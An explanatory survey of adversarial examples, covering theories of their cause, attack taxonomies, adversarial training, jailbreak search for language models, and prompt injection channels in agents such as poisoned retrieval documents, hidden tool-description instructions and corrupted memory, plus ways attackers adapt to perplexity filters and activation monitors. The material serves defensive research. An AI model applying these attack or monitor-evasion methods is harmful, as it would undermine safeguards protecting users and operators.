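Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks on language models as one loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each comes to the goal, selects the promising ones, and updates how it proposes new ones. Four kinds of optimizer can run this loop.

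| Optimizer | How it proposes inputs | What it does with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | Uses slopes to suggest token replacements | Keeps the replacement that most lowers the loss on the wanted output |
| Reinforcement learning | Has a language model write candidates | Adjusts that model's weights so that it writes more candidates like the successful ones |
| Evolutionary search | Alters or combines the best candidates so far | Keeps high scorers for the next round and drops the others |
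| Person | Writes a new attempt | Revises a guess about what the model will accept |

Much of the difficulty comes from the score that guides the search. An image classifier's score changes smoothly with the input, but a jailbreak's score may come from another language model that rates the answer, and the search can end up exploiting that model's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

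A simple program finds attacks on image classifiers far better than a person could by adjusting pixels. Against language models, however, Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled people still regularly succeeded where automated searches failed. They ran automated attacks and an online contest with more than 500 participants, and broke most of twelve published defences. A person can read a refusal, work out what prompted it and try an entirely different approach, whereas an algorithm that makes small edits may need many rounds to get that far.

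### Are the models too linear?

Knowing how attackers search does not explain why a network that classifies ordinary images well has so many harmful inputs close to those images. The cause matters for defence because it affects whether a fix for one attack is likely to work against others.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave too much like the linear model above. Designers choose components that respond nearly linearly because they make networks easier to train. The success of a single gradient step supports this view, as does the fact that the scores for the different labels change almost linearly when an attacker keeps going in the same direction. The wrong answers also persist over a wide range of step sizes, which suggests broad regions of error rather than the small "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had described.

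Near-linearity could also explain transfer, if networks trained on the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier. In one test, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and gave the altered digits to two simpler models. When both the deep network and a linear classifier made an error, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a less linear model that responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When attacked directly, this model misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explained every error that transferred.

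Later results show that linearity cannot be the whole explanation. On a linear model, one step of the fast gradient sign method is the best possible attack, but on deep networks, repeated steps work better. Mądry and colleagues also found harmful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. In a linear model, a change in that direction would lower the loss.

Even if linearity were the full cause, a defence against one kind of change might not work against another. The most an attacker can shift a linear score by moving every input by $\epsilon$ is

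$$\epsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_n|).$$

In the example with 150,528 inputs, the weights have a total size of about 15,053. A second model could put the same total on 100 inputs, with weights of about 150 each. A move of 0.01 on every input shifts both scores by 150, so the two models are equally exposed to that attack. An attacker who may change only one input, but by a full 1.0, can shift the first score by 0.1 and the second by 150. A defence that limits the total size of the weights would constrain both models equally. A model that became less sensitive in every direction would resist both attacks, but Goodfellow and colleagues had trouble training such models. Those non-linear enough to resist attack made many errors even on their training data.

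### Are the models using real patterns that people ignore?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that the cause lies in the data, which contain patterns that help predict an image's label but that people do not notice. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

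They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\geq\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x'\in S(x)} y\,f(x')\Big]\geq\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

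A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It improves accuracy on ordinary images but gives an attacker something to reverse.

Their main experiment tested whether the changes an attack makes carry such information. They took training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used a targeted attack to make an ordinary network misclassify each one as a chosen class. They then labelled each altered image with that chosen class, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

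The new network got 63.3% right when the target labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong target, so the visible content of a picture consistently suggested the wrong answer, and the new network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something about real cats from changes that people could not see.

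They also started from a network trained to withstand attack and built images that kept only the features this network used. A network trained on those images in the ordinary way was considerably robust, although its training included no attacks. The account also fits how attacks transfer between networks, because the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the types most often fooled by attacks on the original network.

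This explanation may not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built examples from which a new network could not learn anything useful, and that other causes may exist. The random-label version also let a small amount of visible information leak into the training set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden patterns count as useful features. The patterns came from networks trained on labelled images, so they may be useful mainly to networks trained the same way.

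Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set $S(x)$, so a pattern that survives small changes to each pixel may not survive a rotation. Training against the small changes would discourage a network from relying on patterns that those changes can reverse, but not from relying on other patterns that a rotation can reverse. A defence against one attack should therefore work against another only to the extent that both attacks exploit the same patterns.

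### Do features interfere inside the network?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by letting features share directions. This works when only a few features are active at a time, because they seldom get in each other's way. An attacker can activate many at once. If feature $i$ overlaps with a target feature by a small amount $c_i$, and the attacker raises it by $\delta_i$, the target appears to rise by

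$$\delta_1c_1+\delta_2c_2+\dots+\delta_mc_m.$$

This is the same sum as in the linear example, but inside the network. A later layer receives the false signal as its input, and the attacker can use the same method there.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. They controlled how much the features shared units by varying how often features were active. More sharing generally made the networks easier to attack, except in one arrangement where features sat in opposite pairs. Training the networks against attacks in turn reduced the sharing.

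Nobody can count the features in a real network directly. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of the image classifier ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe a layer's activity as a short list of features. Versions trained to resist attack were easier to describe with a list of a given length, which suggests less sharing. At the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated about 126 features, and an image altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351. An image altered by the one-step attack activated only 128, which is harder to explain on this account.

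The evidence for real networks is indirect, because Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in them and test whether robustness changed. Even in the small networks, the amount of superposition did not fully determine robustness. Those trained against attacks were often more robust than their superposition would suggest, perhaps because some patterns of overlap are safer than others.

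If superposition is a main cause, reducing it should weaken many attacks together, since they all depend on the same interference. But a network that gave each feature its own direction could represent fewer features, and would probably be less accurate for its size. Gorton and Lewis tested their small networks only against attacks that limit the straight-line distance an input can be moved, so they did not test whether the protection extends to other kinds of attack.

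### Is some error always nearby in high dimensions?

The geometric explanation does not depend on how a network stores or chooses its features. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which every fact about the data is known. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to classify each point by its sphere. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new random points.

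They attacked it with projected gradient descent, projecting each point back onto its own sphere so that the correct answer could not change. The search found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was an average of 0.18 from a random point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction one chooses as north. In 500 dimensions, a random point on a sphere of radius 1 is typically only about 0.045 above or below the equator. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the sphere. The arrangement that keeps those errors as far as possible from everything else is a cap around one pole, but a cap covering 1% of the surface already reaches down to a height of about 0.1. In general, if $\mu$ is the share of points that a model gets wrong and $n$ the number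 of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share $\mu$ of a bell curve begins. For an error rate of 1% it is about 2.33, which gives a distance of 0.104 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. Doubling the distance in 500 dimensions would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The trained networks' errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

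The bound does not apply to a model that makes no errors. With enough data, a network whose form suited the problem learned to separate the two spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is nearly perfect on this task, even under attack. Real photographs are also distributed very differently from points spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the theorem as a warning about geometry and says it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

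Recent work has tried to connect the geometry to actual networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that the number of input dimensions affects both untargeted and targeted attacks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* is related theoretical work. A network with random weights has learned no patterns from data, so predictive features cannot explain why its output changes so easily.

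Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the number of dimensions filled by the images a network confidently assigns to a class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. By one measure, the real photographs in a class vary along only about 10 of them, while the images a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary along about 3,060. Most of these images look like noise. A set that varies along nearly every dimension passes close to every other image, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it.

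Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from those sets. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions. The two measurements are not fully independent, however, because Salvatore and colleagues collected their samples by changing random noise until the network became confident. If a network accepts almost any image after a slight change, the samples will stay close to the original noise and have nearly as many dimensions as the noise. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the sampling method, and it does not establish which property causes the other.

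Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar in language models, where a huge number of meaningless token sequences could lead to the same next word. That would help explain why searches can find gibberish that works. It is less clear that this would explain jailbreaks in ordinary prose, which people write without such a search.

The two geometric accounts lead to different expectations for defence. On the spheres, removing the errors that one attack finds helps little if the overall error rate stays the same, because the remaining errors are still close to most points. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, shrinking the set of images that a network accepts should move that set away from every other image and help against many attacks at once. They measured robustness only against small changes to each pixel, so this remains a prediction for other kinds of attack.

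### Is there too little data?

A network might learn to resist attack if it had many more examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can be true even for a very simple task. Each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, and the two centres are mirror images. Each point has $n$ coordinates. The centres' coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and each example adds noise of size about $n^{1/4}$ to every coordinate. A linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights can still get 99% of new points right if the noise is a small enough multiple of $n^{1/4}$.

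That classifier is easy to attack because most of each weight is noise. The noise averages out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can push every input in the direction of its weight's sign, as in the linear example. The weights have a total size of about $n\times n^{1/4}$, so a limit of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker shift the score by about $\epsilon n^{5/4}$, while the score itself is only about $n$. Averaging $N$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt N$. The attacker's shift falls below the score when

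$$\frac{\epsilon n^{5/4}}{\sqrt N}<n,\quad\text{or}\quad N>\epsilon^2\sqrt n,$$

up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method of any kind can do much better on this task. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of examples must grow roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. Under attack, a network trained against attacks classified 47% of new images correctly, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy on attacked training images. More recently, Salvatore and colleagues note, the leading defences on a public ranking of robust image classifiers have gained from training on extra images made by generative models.

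The amount of extra data depends heavily on the task, as *It Is All About Data* (2023) also concludes from this work. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every input value is either +1 or −1. A classifier for this task can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which erases any small change and removes the need for more examples. Images of handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, and adding this rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for them.

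A shortage of data also does not easily explain why attacks transfer between real networks trained on separate data. In the simple task, two classifiers trained on separate examples would have different noise in their weights, so an attack tuned to one classifier's noise would have little effect on the other. The mislabelled-image experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is further evidence that adversarial examples are not only accidents of a small sample, because a new network trained on the altered images learned something that held for ordinary photographs.

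More data should help against the kind of change the network is trained to resist, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to help against other kinds. Schmidt and colleagues left rotations and changes limited by straight-line distance for later work. Resetting each pixel to black or white is an example of a narrow remedy. It removes faint changes made to every pixel of a handwritten digit, but it would not remove a solid line drawn across the digit.

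## Why are there so many different kinds of attack?

Attacks can differ in what they alter, how the attacker searches, and where the altered input enters the system. A choice in one respect rarely rules out a choice in another, so the number of possible attacks is roughly the product of the number of options in each.

### Changes that keep the meaning

People can recognise a dog in fog, falling snow or a badly compressed photograph. Nobody has a formula for all the changes that leave the dog recognisable. Researchers can describe only some of these changes, usually one visual effect at a time, and each one can become an attack.

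Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built several attacks this way. They started from programs that draw an effect on a picture. Such a program has hidden variables, which are numbers that set details such as the brightness of each snowflake. Normally the program picks them at random, but an attacker can choose them by projected gradient descent. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of the same paper, give the general recipe. If $A$ is the drawing program and $\delta$ the list of hidden variables, the perturbation set is

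$$S_A(x)=\{A(x,\delta) : \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon\},$$

and the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that gives $A(x,\delta)$ the highest loss. The limit $\epsilon$ now applies to the hidden variables, so the pixels themselves may change a great deal. If $A(x,\delta)$ is simply $x+\delta$, the recipe reduces to the ordinary Lp-bounded attack.

The search needs to know how the loss responds to each hidden variable. For a finished image $x'=A(x,\delta)$, the chain rule of calculus gives the answer:

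$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_j}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \delta_j}.$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value $i$, which comes from the network as before. The second is the rate at which that pixel value changes with hidden variable $j$, which comes from the drawing program. The same search therefore works for any effect whose drawing program has usable slopes.

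| Effect | What the program draws | What the attacker optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | A cloudy texture, from an algorithm that normally uses random numbers | The numbers that shape the texture |
| Snow | Small bright flakes scattered over the picture | The brightness of each flake |
| JPEG artefacts | Each small block of the picture as a mixture of wave patterns | The strength of each pattern |
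| Wood grain | Concentric rings from a sine wave | The inputs to the wave, which bend the rings |
| Warping | The original picture with its contents displaced | The direction and distance of each displacement |

Some effects need extra work. JPEG compression rounds the strength of each wave pattern, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the researchers had to make that step differentiable before the search could use it. For warping, they smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together. For wood grain, the program computes $\sin\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ at each pixel $(u,v)$, and the attack slightly changes $u$ and $v$.

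The optimized effects are much more harmful than random ones. In examples from Kang and colleagues, faint optimized snowflakes expose errors better than heavy random snowfall. Kaufmann and colleagues compared gradient search with a random search that tried 1,000 settings for each image. Accuracy was 74.1% under the random search and 7.2% under the gradient search.

People could still recognise most of the attacked images. Human raters, voting in groups of four, labelled 91.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones. The raters did worse on one effect, which greys the picture and shifts the colours in horizontal bars. They labelled 80.2% of those images correctly and found 16% corrupted or ambiguous, so it may be unfair to count some of the classifier's errors on that effect.

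The perturbation sets for different kinds of change can overlap very little. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by 255, far more than the common limit of 8. A limit of 255 would allow the shift, but it would also allow every other image.

The full collection has nineteen effects, including polka dots, whirlpools and prison bars, and nothing suggests the list is close to complete. An attacker could also apply several effects in sequence. There are 342 ordered pairs of different effects, although combining two strong ones may make the picture unrecognisable.

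### Patches and eyeglass frames

Some attackers change the scene in front of the camera. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work that attacked stop-sign recognition with carefully placed patches and face recognition with modified eyeglass frames. A patch attack changes one region of the picture heavily and leaves the rest alone, so a rule that allows only tiny changes everywhere doesn't describe it well.

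The attacker has to print the pattern first and then has little control over how the camera sees it. Distance, angle and lighting all affect the image. A pattern that works in only one exact photograph is therefore of little use, and the attacker looks for one that works on average over many viewing conditions $t$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(t(x,\delta),y)\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the printed pattern and $t(x,\delta)$ is the image that reaches the model when the object $x$ carries that pattern. The pattern must also fit the shape of the object and use colours that a printer can produce.

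Kang and colleagues left physical attacks out of their tests because each one requires a physical object and applies only to certain kinds of image. These requirements also make physical attacks varied, since a pattern made for glasses does not suit a road sign. How much the attacks matter depends on the setting. Gilmer and colleagues' objection that a vandal could just put a bag over the stop sign does not apply to someone trying to walk past a guard in printed glasses.

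### Attacks from interchangeable parts

Two attacks may allow the same changes to an input and differ only in how they search. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) breaks eight well-known attacks on classifiers into parts and finds that they are different selections from one shared set. It divides each attack into a surface, the set of slopes the attacker follows, and a traveler, the procedure for moving the input along them.

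| Part | Belongs to | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, the number the attacker tries to raise or lower | Surface | 4 |
| Saliency map, a rule for deciding which inputs are most worth changing | Surface | 3 |
| Norm, which turns the slopes into a step | Surface | 3 |
| Random starting point | Traveler | 2 (on or off) |
| Change of variables | Traveler | 2 (on or off) |
| Update rule, which sets how each step uses earlier ones | Traveler | 4 |

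The options for the norm show what such a choice does. Under $L_\infty$, the attack keeps only the sign of each slope, as the fast gradient sign method does. Under $L_2$, it scales the whole list of slopes to a fixed length, which gives steeper slopes a larger share of the step. The $L_0$ version changes only the one value with the steepest slope. The change of variables is a way of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. Instead of resetting values that go out of range, the attacker searches over a free number $w$ and computes the pixel value as

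$$x'=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w)+1\big),$$

which is always in range.

In this scheme, projected gradient descent is the standard training loss with no saliency map, the $L_\infty$ norm, a random start, no change of variables and plain gradient steps. Turning off the random start gives the older repeated-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues introduced. Since most parts work with most others, the researchers could try every selection:

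$$4\times3\times3\times2\times2\times4=576.$$

Eight of these were already known, which leaves 568 new attacks from only eighteen options.

Some of the new attacks were better than the known ones. Sheatsley and colleagues measured how much each attack had to change images of handwritten digits to bring a network's accuracy below 1%. By the $L_2$ measure, the best new attack needed half as much change as the best of the known attacks. The reduction was 41% for $L_0$ and 8% for $L_\infty$.

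No attack was best everywhere. The ten strongest $L_2$ attacks on an ordinary digit network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a network trained to resist attack. The ranking also varied across the seven datasets, which included phishing websites, network intrusions and malware as well as images. For $L_\infty$ attacks, a good attack on digits was almost always good on pictures of clothing, and the rankings on the two intrusion datasets were also very similar. The ranking on CIFAR-10 photographs matched none of the others. An evaluator who picks the strongest attack from one published comparison may therefore choose one that is weak against the system being tested.

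The 568 attacks search only three perturbation sets, though, and many of them perform almost alike. If a defender could prove that a model is right everywhere in one of those sets, no search of that set would find an error. A defender who has only run tests can't rule out errors, because a new combination of parts may find one that earlier combinations missed.

The choice of search also combines with the choice of visual effect. The scheme has 192 attacks for each norm. If all of them could run on the hidden variables of each of the nineteen effects, there would be 3,648 combinations. Many would be redundant or useless, but nobody could tell which without trying them.

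### How many texts could an attacker try?

Text offers far more possible inputs than anyone could test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens has

$$100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$$

possible values. The gradient-guided search with about 256,000 queries, which Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used to test defences in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, covers only about one string in $4\times10^{94}$. Even if only one string in $10^{50}$ worked as a jailbreak, there would be $10^{50}$ of them, so a defender could not get far by listing and blocking the strings that attackers have already found.

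Such a search can miss inputs that exist. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two earlier text searches on Vicuna, a chat model trained against harmful output. The attacker could alter up to 30 tokens, and neither search succeeded more than 8% of the time. The researchers then ran searches on cases where they knew a working input existed, and those searches failed too. They concluded that the poor results gave little evidence about the models' safety. Within months, the search that Jain and colleagues studied succeeded on 79% of its goals against a version of Vicuna, though the goals were different from those in the earlier tests.

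The strings from that search are mostly gibberish, so they are easy to recognise. Jain and colleagues caught almost all of them with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They set the threshold to let through every harmful request in plain words, because the filter was meant to detect the strings added to such requests. It therefore offered no protection against an attacker who writes fluently.

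There are also many fluent attacks. If ten words in a request each have three interchangeable options, the request has $3^{10}$ = 59,049 wordings with nearly the same meaning. An attacker can also change the whole approach. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) lists families of attack such as hypothetical scenarios, attempts to override instructions, reframing of the context and step-by-step pressure. Each family can be used for many requests, in many wordings.

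### More places to put an attack

Each new kind of input that a model accepts gives an attacker something else to alter. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues describe models in which one network turns an image into a list of numbers and another converts that list into the form the language model uses for tokens. An attacker with the weights can change the image gradually by gradient descent, which is not possible with words. The team found these models easy to attack through images, even though searches for adversarial text had done badly. Recorded sound also consists of numbers that an attacker can adjust in small steps, so models that accept audio may have a similar weakness.

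Attacking a model through retrieved documents requires a different technique. Many systems look up texts relevant to a user's question and add them to the model's input. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants a false text in the collection being searched. The lookup system must select this text for the target question, and the language model must then give the attacker's answer, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive. The attacker writes one passage to meet each condition and joins them. Xu and Parhi group PoisonedRAG with attacks on training, but the attack changes none of the model's weights, so it fits equally well among attacks on inputs.

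Agents, language models that plan and use tools over many steps, add more channels for attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives several examples. A tool's description can contain hidden instructions. A document found in a web search can corrupt the agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. One compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others that trust it. A long conversation also lets the attacker choose the order and timing of messages, so no single message contains the whole request.

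Chu sorts attacks by the part of the system they target and by how long they take to have an effect. The parts are the underlying model, planning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the software supply chain, and governance. The four time scales run from attacks that take effect within a single call to those that build up across sessions or lie dormant in a model's weights. Across 116 papers, Chu counted 144 placements in the resulting grid of 28 combinations. Only nine concerned the slower attacks on coordination, the supply chain or governance, where Chu places the most severe threats. One person did all the sorting and nobody checked it independently, so the exact counts are uncertain.

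An attacker can use more than one channel at once. An agent that reads user messages, images, documents, tool results and its own stored notes has five channels, so an attacker can choose one or more of them in 31 ways. Chu argues that a control on one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on the user's messages does not check instructions in a tool's description.

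### Do the attacks share a few mechanisms?

Attacks that look different might exploit the same few weaknesses. If so, counting each wording, visual effect and channel as a separate kind of attack would greatly exaggerate the defender's problem.

Transfer is one reason to think so. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open-weight language models from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 ordinary prompts and checked whether the models' activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer, grouped the same prompts together. Among the 380 pairs of models, similarity strongly predicted transfer. Strong jailbreaks transferred well in every highly similar pair and in some pairs that were not very similar.

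This shows that different models can share a weakness, but not that different attacks exploit the same one. A role-playing attack and a gibberish string could both transfer widely for different reasons. The image effects also transfer only partly. When Kaufmann and colleagues optimized eight effects against one network, its average accuracy fell from 75.2% to 13.2%. On the same altered images, the accuracy of a network with a different design fell only from 78.5% to 60.0%.

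A more direct test compares what different attacks do inside one model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) sets out a method for this. For each type of jailbreak $j$, it takes $N$ requests in two versions, with and without the jailbreak, and averages the difference in activations at a given layer:

$$v_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i^{\text{jailbreak}}-a_i^{\text{plain}}\big).$$

If two types of jailbreak work the same way, their vectors $v_j$ should be similar, and using one type's vector to counteract jailbreaks should also weaken the other type. The second result would be stronger evidence, because two vectors can be similar without having the same effect on the model's answers.

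Studies of activations find common patterns but differ on what the patterns are. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) reports that different jailbreaks consistently shift activations away from the region that plainly harmful requests occupy, beginning in the early layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports almost the reverse, with the activations of successful jailbreaks moving gradually towards the harmful region and filling it in the later layers.

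The difference matters for explaining why the attacks work. If a jailbreak moves a request out of the harmful region, the model may be failing to detect the harm. If the request ends up inside that region and the model answers anyway, the failure seems to come later, between detecting harm and refusing. The results may differ because the studies used different models, attacks or ways of drawing the regions. Both findings would have to hold on the same models before anyone could claim a common mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, still describe the mechanisms as poorly understood and note that earlier work relied mainly on linear methods.

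New jailbreaks may also recombine elements that attackers have used before. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, presented in 2026, models an attacker who hides a harmful aim by combining skills, and a defender who responds. The best attack in this model closely resembles many existing prompting methods, which suggests that those methods have a common structure. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show what share of new jailbreaks in use are recombinations. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes tools that testers already use to build attacks by combining tactics from shared collections.

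Even if attackers only recombined existing tactics, there would still be many attacks. Eighteen options were enough to produce 576 image attacks. If language-model attackers had only 30 basic tactics and used up to three at a time, they would have 4,525 combinations before choosing any words. But new attacks would be more predictable, because a defender could study the 30 tactics and how they interact.

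The case for a common cause looks strongest for attacks through tools. Chu attributes every such attack in the survey to "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives outside text the authority that should belong to its user or developer. This fits the earlier explanation of prompt injection, that the model receives instructions and the material it should process as one stream of text. But Chu's description is broad enough to cover almost any successful injection, and it does not provide a way to tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one.

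The evidence supports some shared causes within families of attack, but not a short list of causes that covers every attack. A warped photograph, a gibberish string and a false document may all depend on a model's sensitivity to unusual inputs, though no study here has shown that a single fix would stop all three.

### What would follow for defenders?

If most jailbreaks shared an internal mechanism, defenders could pay less attention to wording. A monitor could look for the common pattern in the activations, whatever text produced it. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* argues for examining internal representations because the prompts keep changing. *ASGuard* (2025) describes an earlier method, Circuit Breakers, which redirects the internal representations associated with harmful outputs so that the model does not complete them. Circuit Breakers acts on what the model is about to produce, so in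 principle it needs no list of attack types.

Testing would take less work too, because an evaluator could choose a few strong attacks for each mechanism and skip thousands of variants. Developers could share what they learned, since a weakness in one model would probably appear in similar ones. Shared weaknesses would also help attackers, who could prepare an attack on a model they control and then use it against several others.

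Attackers could also adapt to a monitor. Jain and colleagues tested this against their perplexity filter by adding a second term to the search, so that it favored strings that were both harmful and predictable. Such strings were hard to find, and the attack soon lost its effect. An attacker with access to a model's activations could add a similar term to suppress the monitored pattern. If the pattern is necessary for the jailbreak, removing it should make the jailbreak fail. If it only tends to accompany successful jailbreaks, the search may find one without it.

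## Why must a defence work against attacks it was not built for?

The variety of attacks would matter less if designers could rely on a defence built against a few of them to stop the rest. The argument that they can't has four premises.

1. The attacker chooses an attack after the defender has fixed the defence.
2. Nobody can list the possible attacks in advance.
3. The attacker needs only one attack that works.
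4. Protection against one kind of attack often fails to carry over to another.

If all four hold, a defence's success against the attacks it was built for is poor evidence of how well it will work in use.

The first premise is true of most systems that face real opponents. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The second holds because attackers can combine effects, wordings and channels in so many ways.

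The third changes how to score a defence. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks open to the attacker, and $S_A(x)$ the changed inputs that attack $A$ can produce. Against an attacker who is free to choose, robust accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ \min_{x'\in S_A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

Accuracy against an attacker who can choose any attack in $\mathcal{A}$ for each image is never higher than accuracy against the most effective single attack, and it can be lower. Suppose a classifier gets half its images right under adversarial fog and half right under adversarial snow. If an attacker can choose between fog and snow for each image, the classifier's accuracy is 50% when it gets the same half right under both, but zero when it gets opposite halves right.

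The argument depends on the fourth premise, which is an empirical claim. If training a classifier against fog also protected it from snow, warping and every other attack, it would hardly matter that the attacker moves last. Most of the measurements concern adversarial training, which was for years the leading defence for image classifiers.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Mądry and colleagues, who made projected gradient descent the standard attack, wrote this as a minimum of a maximum:

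$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L_\theta(x',y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Training alternates between the two.

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image, using the model's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step to lower that loss.
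4. Take a new batch and attack again, because the old attacks were aimed at weights that have since changed.

Step 3 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which image is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization theory, justifies this shortcut under certain conditions. One is that the attack has found the worst image, but in practice it finds only a bad one. The attack also adds computation. An attack of ten steps needs ten gradient calculations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

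The formula contains one perturbation set, $S(x)$, and gives the model no credit for resisting anything outside it. A linear model shows what this does to the weights. As in the earlier linear example, an attacker who can move every input by up to $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon$ times the total size of the weights, so adversarial training penalises that total. The model does best by relying on the few inputs that separate the classes most strongly. Now suppose the attacker has a total budget of $\epsilon$ to divide among the inputs, which is a limit on the $L_1$ norm. He spends it all on the input with the largest weight, and the worst change is

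$$\epsilon\,\max_i|w_i|.$$

Training against this attacker penalises only the largest weight, so the model does best by spreading its reliance over many inputs.

It can be impossible for one model to withstand two kinds of attack. Suppose each input is a list of 101 numbers. In class A, the first number is 1 and the other hundred are 0.1. In class B, every sign is reversed. One attacker can change every number by 0.2, and another can change the numbers by a total of 2. A model that uses only the first number withstands the first attacker, who can lower it from 1 to 0.8, but not the second, who can lower it to −1. A model that adds up the other hundred numbers withstands the second attacker, who can lower the sum only from 10 to 8, but not the first, who can lower it to −10.

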